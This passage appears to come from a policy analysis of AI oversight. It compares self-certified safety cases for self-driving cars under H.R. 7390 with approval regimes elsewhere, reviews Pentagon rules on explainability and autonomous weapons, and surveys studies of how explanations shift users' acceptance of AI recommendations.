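H.R. 7390 also contains a preemption clause that would override state law. A state could not prohibit a manufacturer "in whole or in part" from selling a self-driving vehicle, or introducing it into interstate commerce, if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. The safety case would block a state ban even if NHTSA had not read it or found it convincing. The bill also doesn't delay preemption until NHTSA has written its rules on what a safety case must contain.

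The bill's effect depends on each state's existing rules. Sidley lists restrictions now in force, including permit schemes, rules that allow only testing and pilot projects, and bans on vehicles with nobody behind the wheel. In a state with few rules, the bill would add a federal duty and remove very little. In a state that examines developers before granting permits, it could replace that examination with a document the state has no right to see.

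The bill leaves some other checks in place. Compliance would not protect a manufacturer from common-law liability, so an injured pedestrian could still sue and might obtain the safety case as evidence. States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment. They could also enforce a safety-case requirement identical to the federal one. Sidley reads the draft's preemption clause as aimed at restrictions on sale, which may leave states free to regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an operating licence. Courts would have to decide whether each state law is preempted.

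The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), offered by Representative Gus Bilirakis, makes the boundary more explicit, though not necessarily more favourable to states. It preserves state authority over the operation of vehicles where it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. A state that stopped a robotaxi because it drives badly would be acting on the system's performance. The substitute also replaces the manufacturer's conclusion that there is no unreasonable risk with the vaguer claim that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". It adds monitoring of vehicles in use to the safety case, but only as an optional element.

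### Cruise and the power to suspend a permit

California has shown what a state can do with a permit scheme. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials video of the crash only up to the first stop, and that they learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024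 that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads, and the company soon paused its driverless operations across the country. It later paid federal penalties for inaccurate reporting, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The voluntary self-assessment that Cruise published in 2018 had never led to comparable consequences. Disclosure mattered in October 2023 because officials could check Cruise's account against another source and suspend its permit the same day.

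H.R. 7390 would weaken both conditions. Courts would have to decide whether the preemption clause still lets a state suspend a manufacturer's permit for poor driving. States would also no longer be able to require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them, and would instead get access to a federal database. Manufacturers would have 30 days after a crash to file a report, or 10 days after learning of it, whichever is later. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash, when a report under the bill's timetable might not yet have been filed.

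The database would let regulators calculate crash rates, because manufacturers would report their systems' mileage every quarter for at least five years. Crash reports alone don't show whether ten crashes happened over 100,000 miles or 10 million, a hundredfold difference in the crash rate.

### The 12–11 vote and the arguments

At a January hearing on the discussion draft, the Center for Auto Safety's director, Brooks (2026), compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The last part exaggerates, because NHTSA could demand the document, as Brooks acknowledged in his testimony, though it would usually have to suspect a problem first. Brooks also objected that the bill would leave out partly automated cars, which need constant human supervision and have been involved in far more deaths. He warned that mandatory arbitration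 clauses could keep passengers' claims out of court, which would weaken the liability that the bill preserves.

Some of Brooks's complaints about preemption apply less well to the bill as introduced. He told the subcommittee that the draft would intrude on traffic law, insurance and registration, but the February text expressly protects all three. His central objection, that the bill would restrict the states before any federal standard for safe driving existed, still applies.

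Supporters answered that the current system is worse. Speaking for the carmakers' association, Cain argued that federal legislation would strengthen oversight and end a patchwork in which developers sometimes face different rules from street to street (*Written Testimony of Hilary Cain*, 2026). On the day of the vote, Latta told Fox News that there was no federal framework at all (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). Tesla said the bill would save American lives.

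Cain and Latta are right that a compulsory safety case is more than federal law requires now. Some state restrictions are also poor safety tests, since a ban on cars with no one behind the wheel blocks a very safe system along with a dangerous one. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, most of them in crashes that involve human drivers, so such bans will lead to avoidable deaths if self-driving cars prove much safer. These are reasons to replace state rules with a good federal test, but the bill doesn't contain one. Cain nearly concedes this in testimony, praising the crash database as a source of evidence for future federal performance rules, which Cain says "are needed".

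The subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that every Democrat voted against it, while the other 11 bills that day passed by voice vote. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who wrote the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that she still expected a bipartisan law eventually, and that opponents objected to preemption and weak data reporting.

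### The bill and the rulemaking by December 2026

H.R. 7390 has not become law. The last action listed in Congress Docket, a bill tracker, was the subcommittee vote in June, and the tracker did not mark the bill as amended. Both versions of the bill contain the safety case, the on-request clause and the preemption clause, so all three would be in whichever text the full committee took up.

The full Energy and Commerce Committee approved a separate vehicle-safety bill, H.R. 7389, by 48 votes to 1. Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* describes the plan to combine it with the transport package that contains the truck rules. Peters and colleagues note that H.R. 7389 had no major provisions on self-driving vehicles, although committee leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final package.

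That package stalled too. In July, Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that it would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. Congress then extended the existing transport law to 11 December, which put off the decision until after the midterm elections (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). The Democrats won the House, and Rick Larsen, the likely next chair of the transport committee, said in November that his committee would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Larsen's committee handles the truck rules, but cars belong to Energy and Commerce, where all the subcommittee's Democrats had voted no. Unless Congress acts by early January 2027, H.R. 7390 will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

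NHTSA has also begun work on something closer to a driving test. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison describes a plan to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles and tests to measure them. He wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The national strategy released on 3 September 2026 includes the same goal. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the U.S. Department of Transportation promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", along with fewer regulatory barriers and wider commercial use.

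NHTSA is already proposing to remove requirements written for human drivers, such as visible gear positions and windscreen wipers. Most of these changes are sensible for a car with no driver, but they could take effect years before the competency tests, and faults are already appearing on public roads. Claims Journal reports that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The SELF DRIVE Act lists school buses among the things a system must be able to detect and respond to. A developer could have sincerely written that its cars did this, attached test results, and discovered the error only when the cars encountered real school buses.

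### Approval by an authority before use

Other jurisdictions also rely on a manufacturer's safety argument, but an authority must accept it before the vehicle is used. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives this decision to the transport secretary, who may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so the scheme has little track record yet.

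Since 2022, European Union Regulation 2022/1426 has required manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles to submit their safety concept and supporting evidence to a national approval authority. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines the submission and runs its own tests on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must report on the vehicles' safety after approval. As adopted, the regulation also restricted production to small series, which limited how many vehicles a mistaken approval could put on the road.

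The suggested benchmark in the EU regulation is about one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day would need 1,000 days to cover 10 million hours, and even that would be too little to measure the rate with confidence. An authority therefore cannot establish such a figure by road testing before launch, and has to rely partly on simulations, component tests and an argument that connects them to real traffic. That is a good reason to demand a safety case, and equally to have someone other than the manufacturer check it for flaws.

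The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved a global technical regulation for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Covington reports that the United States supported it, along with China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain. The regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking. Even then, manufacturers might not need approval before sale, because the UN agreement behind global technical regulations also accommodates countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The forum prepared a companion text for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves each vehicle type before sale.

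| Rule | Who judges the safety argument before use | Benchmark for driving |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law now | Nobody, since it requires no argument | None |
| H.R. 7390 (not law) | The manufacturer | No unreasonable risk, by the manufacturer's criteria |
| H.R. 8870, trucks (not law) | Depends on the standard regulators would write | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle |
| UK Act of 2024 | The transport secretary | Careful and competent human drivers |
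| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | No unreasonable risk, with an indicative death rate |
| UN global technical regulation | Depends on the country that adopts it | Common requirements, once adopted |

Prior approval does not guarantee effective review. European and American authorities approved Volkswagen's diesel cars for years before independent road tests exposed software that cheated the emissions test. An authority without the staff or data to challenge a safety case may approve nearly everything. But it can still refuse before the vehicle is on the road, which NHTSA could not do under H.R. 7390.

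### Explaining a single driving decision

None of these rules makes permission depend on explaining why a neural network made a particular driving decision. The closest provision in H.R. 7390 requires an explanation of how the system responds to "any potential crash". Read literally, this is impossible to satisfy, because nobody can list every potential crash. In practice a manufacturer would probably describe types of crash, the sensors that detect them and the manoeuvres available. It could do this without knowing why the network classified one shadow as a pedestrian and another as a patch of tar. Under the British and European rules, the system is also assessed as a whole, through its design, tests and record.

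For permission to drive, this is probably the right choice. A car makes many small decisions on every trip, and explaining a few of them would reveal little about how often it crashes. Explanations are more useful after something has gone wrong. Engineers who reconstructed the Cruise crash found that the software had misclassified it as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change that response.

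## Military systems: explanation as a means to trust and adoption

The US Department of Defense writes and applies most of the rules for fielding its own weapons, so it has no outside regulator to satisfy, as a carmaker does with a safety case. It became interested in explainability largely because officials thought soldiers and analysts would either ignore software they couldn't understand or rely on it in the wrong situations.

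### DARPA's programme and "appropriate" trust

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced its Explainable AI programme in August 2016. It argued that AI systems would be more effective if they could explain their decisions to the people using them. DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain without much loss of accuracy, and it wanted users to be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. In one of its examples, software that sifts large amounts of data gives an intelligence analyst a recommendation, and the analyst has to decide whether to investigate further.

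DARPA wanted users to trust systems "appropriately," which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An analyst who learns from the explanations to reject the software's bad alerts meets that goal, even though the analyst now accepts fewer alerts than before. But DARPA justified the spending by arguing that soldiers would get less out of systems they didn't understand, so wider use was part of the aim from the start.

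About a dozen research teams worked on the DARPA programme between 2017 and 2021. Some altered neural networks so that they learned features a person could name. Others built models with a more readable structure, and others gave post-hoc explanations by treating a model as a black box and fitting a simpler one to its behaviour. The programme produced many papers and a public software toolkit, but no standard that later weapons had to meet.

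The programme's managers published a retrospective in 2021, drawing on user studies with more than 12,000 participants. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. The effect on users' performance was less certain. Explanations helped when the task was hard enough, and particularly when the AI was wrong, but the effort of reading them could also make people do worse. Users' preference probably matters more for adoption than their performance does, and they can prefer explanations even when these don't help them.

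### The "traceable" principle and the responsible-AI pathway

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" is the closest to explainability. It calls for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, supported by auditable methods, data sources and design documents. The advisory board that drafted the principles had written "technical experts", which the department broadened to "relevant personnel". But most of what the principle requires is documentation, so a soldier could use a fully traceable system without learning why it produced a particular output.

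The adoption motive is clearest in the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed in June 2022. It names trust as the department's desired result and warns that without it, soldiers and commanders will not use AI effectively and the public will not support it. It calls responsible AI a force multiplier, a military term for anything that lets the same troops achieve more. It also rejects treating responsibility as a checklist to complete at the last minute. A practical argument for this is that faults found just before fielding are expensive to fix, and by then many people want the project to go ahead.

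The pathway includes explanation, but it relies mainly on training, testing, real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback to earn soldiers' trust. Seeking adoption also has a legitimate purpose, because a crew that ignores a good missile-warning system may die as a result.

The principles do not seem to have stopped many projects. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects did not always adhere closely to the department's own guidelines, and a guideline does not restrain deployment if a project can depart from it and continue.

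### Directive 3000.09: which parts can stop a weapon

The department does have a stronger rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can watch and halt.

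The directive does not ban any of these. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters this and called the update "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A defence official gave a rather different impression in NOTUS's June 2026 article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe what the military does, but the directive doesn't require it. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service points out need not mean manual control.

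| Requirement | Who decides | Can it stop a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Yes, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver |
| Approval before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Yes, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver |
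| Realistic testing | The department's testers and the officials who use their results | Yes, if officials act on a bad result |
| Interface "readily understandable to trained operators" | The same officials | In principle, but the directive sets no pass mark |
| Consistency with the 2020 AI principles | The same officials | In principle, but the principles are very general |

Of these requirements, the interface requirement comes closest to an explainability requirement that soldiers would notice. It is meant to let operators make informed decisions about using the weapon, so they need to see what the system is doing and know how to activate and deactivate it. The 2023 text also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. This goes further, but those personnel may be engineers rather than operators.

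Suppose an operator's screen shows three vehicles, one of them marked as a missile launcher, with the boundary of the permitted area and a button to abort. Trained operators find the display easy to understand, so the interface passes. But the software mistakes one fuel truck in eight for a launcher, and only a test with real fuel trucks would reveal the error. The directive requires such tests. A weapon must function as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and it must stop or request input from the operator if it can't complete an engagement within the commander's intended limits. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must go through testing again.

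Testing and senior approval are therefore the main ways of separating good weapons from bad ones. A weapon must also have an understandable interface, but a good explanation does not excuse it from the other conditions. Under the FDA's exemption, by contrast, an explanation helps take software out of review altogether. The weapon's reviewers belong to the department that wants it but not to the office that developed it, which makes them more independent than under H.R. 7390, where the carmaker judges its own safety case.

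Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but still need ordinary testing and legal review. They include semi-autonomous weapons with no mode designed for autonomous operation, and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. The second exemption is sensible because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond.

The first exemption depends on a boundary that is hard to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the case of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or have begun choosing targets themselves. The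 department has not defined how specific a "specific target group" must be. A broad reading would let more weapons avoid the senior review, even if people could explain little about how the drones recognise a tank.

### Reviews in private, waivers and notice to Congress

The Pentagon is not publicly known to have refused approval to any weapon under the directive. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The process may barely have worked for its first ten years. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that the old directive required approval for certain systems without explaining how to seek it, and that the 2023 version explained how.

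The lack of public information about refusals is hard to interpret. The reviewers may approve everything, or project offices may drop weak proposals early because they expect to face three senior officials. In the second case, the review would be effective even without any refusals. Nobody outside the department can estimate how often unsafe weapons pass compared with safe ones. Just Security notes that there are no reports of the United States deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also that the department has not directly denied it.

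The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Until recently, the law did not specifically require the department to tell Congress about these waivers. AGORA's copy of the enacted *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive and give its rationale, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. An earlier law already required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and section 1061 requires those reports to cover legal reviews too.

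This is also a duty to explain, which falls on the person who waives the check. It doesn't delay the weapon, since the notice can arrive a month after the waiver. Congress can then object, hold hearings or withhold money. The duty may still restrain officials a little, because a weak rationale is embarrassing in writing.

### The January 2026 memorandum

The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, changed its tone in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive requirements not set by statute.

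The memorandum does not mention the 2020 ethical principles or use the words "explainable" or "traceable". The closest it comes to explanation is in describing an intelligence project on deterrence, which is supposed to produce "interpretable results". Its passage on responsible AI gives the phrase a new meaning, under which the department is to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Contracts for AI services were to include a standard "any lawful use" clause within 180 days. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts how the Pentagon then acted against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

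Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09, but he told the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the new board's waiver power could in theory apply to it. If the board waived a test required by the directive under its own authority, the department might argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive and that Congress was not entitled to notice. Congress probably did not intend that result, but the wording allows the argument.

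Fast model updates may also be hard to reconcile with the directive's requirement for new testing. A new office chatbot can be deployed within 30 days without affecting any weapon. But if the same model helps a weapon recognise targets, changing it could mean repeating tests that take longer than a month.

### The June order and the missing revision

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

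On safety, the new memorandum asks for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct the system. Reliability and robustness are matters for testing. Understanding a system may well help someone steer or correct it, but the memorandum never requires an explanation, although it does order standard methods for testing and evaluation.

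The 90-day period ended on 3 September, and the department had not published a revised directive by 5 December. It could have finished one without releasing it, though the law requires notice to the defence committees within 30 days of any change. On the public record, the 2023 version still applies.

The department has meanwhile gone ahead with a new organisation to field these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Its mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. The officials in charge noted that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the secretary can delegate existing authorities.

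Some senators want parts of the directive in statute, where a new secretary could not simply rewrite them. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's draft defence bill would write into law some of the testing rules on fully autonomous weapons. The bill would also make the department report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. The draft contains little about what human judgment should involve.

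### Did the department see explanation as a brake?

A department in a hurry stopped asking for explanations. The simplest inference is that officials thought explanations slowed them down, which would be evidence against the idea that requiring them speeds up deployment.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because Hegseth's memorandum names "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate but does not list explanation. If explanation duties had been holding up projects, that list was the obvious place to include them. The record is better evidence that officials thought testing slowed projects down.

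Another possible reason for the silence is that people under pressure to use AI need less persuading. From 2016 to 2022 the department was trying to win over users who might refuse to work with AI. By January 2026 Hegseth could order the services to adopt it, have officials measure how much they used it, and base future funding mainly on those measurements. One of the memorandum's projects gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. On this view, explanation had been a means of speeding adoption, and the department stopped needing it.

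Public documents can't settle which account is right. Internal records might, if they showed that projects stalled because nobody could explain a model, or that commanders accepted a system only after seeing an explanation. For US weapons, though, the public documents are evidence against the most worrying version of the thesis. The department promoted understanding to increase use, but it did not let an explanation replace testing or senior approval. The pressure on those checks in 2026 came from an open demand for speed.

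### Who would use the explanation?

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argued in a 2024 article, *Explainable AI in the military domain*, that explainability matters less in combat than its supporters suppose. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so there is no opaque model to explain, and most of the rest use fairly simple AI that is easy to explain. For the opaque systems that remain, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design them and track down their faults. Soldiers gain more from training with a system and learning how to work alongside it than from an explanation of it. Wood adds that explainability may do harm, because people may assume that an explainable system can be used with less risk of error.

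Wood presents this as a caution against overrating explainability and does not want armed forces to abandon it. But the claim that most military AI is simple is weaker now. NOTUS reports that models such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and few systems are harder to explain. The claim about engineers holds up better, because an engineer has days to work out why a classifier confuses fuel trucks with launchers and can then fix it, while a soldier under fire lacks the time and means to do either.

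By contrast, an author writing for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, wants armed forces to prioritise explainability. A good argument for this is that the law of war requires people who plan an attack to do what is feasible to verify that the target is a military one. An officer who can't find out why software labelled a building a barracks has less information for verifying the label. Wood's position suggests the reply that the officer should check the building against other intelligence, not against the software's explanation.

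Much of this disagreement is about how much time people have to decide. When a strike is planned over two days, an analyst can use an explanation to find and check the photograph or intercepted call behind the recommendation. A crew defending a ship doesn't have time to do that and has to rely on earlier testing. Similarly, the FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions from regulation, even if the software explains its recommendations.

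Other writers think explanation helps less with effectiveness than with blame, mainly by establishing who made a mistake after it happens. That is useful even though it doesn't make the weapon more accurate, but it can also lead to operators being blamed for the designers' faults.

### Lavender and Minab

Two cases come up constantly in these arguments, and neither is good evidence about explanation.

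In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender, which six Israeli intelligence officers told him scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

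According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it about 90% accurate. Officers then did not have to examine why it had picked a person or look at the raw intelligence. If that is right, the army approved the system by testing its outcomes against a very low standard. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Explanations could have helped only if officers had time and a reason to read them, and nothing in the reporting shows that a lack of explanations caused the errors.

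The second case is Project Maven, a US effort that began in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. It grew into a targeting system, built by the software company Palantir, that combines many sources of intelligence. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that it killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir maintains in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

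The military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds on average. This average is a poor measure of how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets long in advance. At a hearing in September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

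Directive 3000.09 would probably not have covered Maven's recommendations, because it excludes systems that are not themselves weapons. CSIS proposes to close this gap by treating the whole process of finding and striking a target as a weapon system.

If the reports of outdated data are correct, an explanation of the software's output might not have saved the school, because it could have accurately shown that the building was on a list of military sites. The date when that entry was last checked would have been more useful. Recording such dates is part of documenting data sources, which falls under the "traceable" principle. Even then, someone would have had to read the date, doubt the entry and have the authority to hold the strike.

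## How explanations change what users accept

The FDA exempts some medical software because a doctor can review the basis for its advice, and the Pentagon hoped that explanations would lead soldiers to trust their systems. Both expect an explanation to change what people do with a recommendation. The easiest change to measure is how often people accept it. But a higher acceptance rate doesn't mean better judgement, because people may also be accepting more wrong recommendations.

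People can make two opposite mistakes with a machine's advice. Automation bias leads them to accept output they should have checked. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. A Patriot missile system's automated identification failed, and its operators followed a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Algorithm aversion leads people to reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement, despite evidence that the machine is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes, so a measure of it has to count both.

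### Why more acceptance can mean worse decisions

In a hypothetical example, users accept 70% of a system's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. After the developer adds explanations, they accept 90% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. A decision is correct if the user accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

| Per 100 recommendations | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Correct decisions |
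|---|---|---|---|
| System right 80 times, no explanations | 56 | 8 | 68 |
| System right 80 times, explanations | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| System right 50 times, no explanations | 35 | 20 | 65 |
| System right 50 times, explanations | 45 | 40 | 55 |

With the better system, correct decisions rise from 68 to 76, while accepted errors double from 8 to 16. With the worse system, accepted errors also double, and correct decisions fall from 65 to 55. The explanations and the users' response to them are the same in both cases. If the system is right with probability p, explanations change the share of correct decisions by

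0.20p − 0.40(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. Nobody can tell whether these explanations help without knowing how accurate the system is.

The calculation also gives every mistake equal weight. With the better system, explanations prevent 16 wrongful rejections and cause 8 wrongful acceptances, so they do net harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a drug with dangerous side effects, but less plausible for a reminder to book a screening test.

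The pass-rate ratio measures how well users screen recommendations. It rises from 0.57 (0.40 / 0.70) without explanations to 0.89 (0.80 / 0.90) with them, which means users accept wrong recommendations almost as often as correct ones. Screening weakens even with the better system, where decisions improve because users defer more often to a system that is usually right. Users who accepted all of its recommendations without checking would do better still, with 80 correct decisions. An experiment can therefore find that explanations improve results even though they have weakened the human check.

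### Empty reasons at the copying machine

The best-known evidence that people respond to the mere form of an explanation is about requests from other people. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports an experiment on 120 people using a copying machine at a New York university. Just before each person paid, an experimenter asked to use the machine first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

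| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Popular accounts usually report only the small favour, where the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For the large favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. Langer and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to think about the reason once agreeing took some effort. If this carries over to AI, empty explanations should be more persuasive in routine decisions than in grave ones.

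The experiment is too small to support much, though. In its famous comparison, 14 of 15 people agreed when given an empty reason, and 9 of 15 agreed when given none. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), pools the small and large favours and finds that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. Even the difference in this effect between small and large favours, which was the main theoretical point, is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

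Valerie Folkes ran three more studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the content. Two of the studies could have reproduced the 1978 result, but neither did. Folkes changed some of the wording, so this is only a partial replication. In their reply, Langer and colleagues said that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the 1978 experiment famous.

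### Placebo explanations and unreliable machines

Later researchers tried the same idea on software. Their systems were far weaker than current models, so the experiments are outdated as evidence about AI. They are still useful as evidence of how people read explanations, which has probably changed less.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) used a prototype that recommended food. They divided 30 people into three groups, which saw no explanation, a real explanation, or a placebo that conveyed no information. They found that the placebo could produce similar levels of trust to the real explanation. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. It also measured reported trust, and someone can report trusting a nutrition app without eating what it suggests.

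*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) is more relevant to safety because it studied an unreliable system on a task that users could hardly assess themselves. In an online experiment with 162 participants, those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly higher trust than those who saw only the predictions, and they also revised their initial predictions to align with the system's.

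But an experiment on pop music had the opposite result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser, and gave some of them "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its answer. Fewer of those people followed the AI, and participants in general tended towards their own intuitions. One possible reason for the difference is that most people have opinions about songs, so they can compare a dubious explanation with their own view, which they can't do on a task they can't assess. This would be bad for safety, since people most need help from an explanation when they can't judge the answer unaided. However, this reason is incomplete, because *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier work in which explanations of every kind did little for the performance of users with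 limited knowledge of the subject.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

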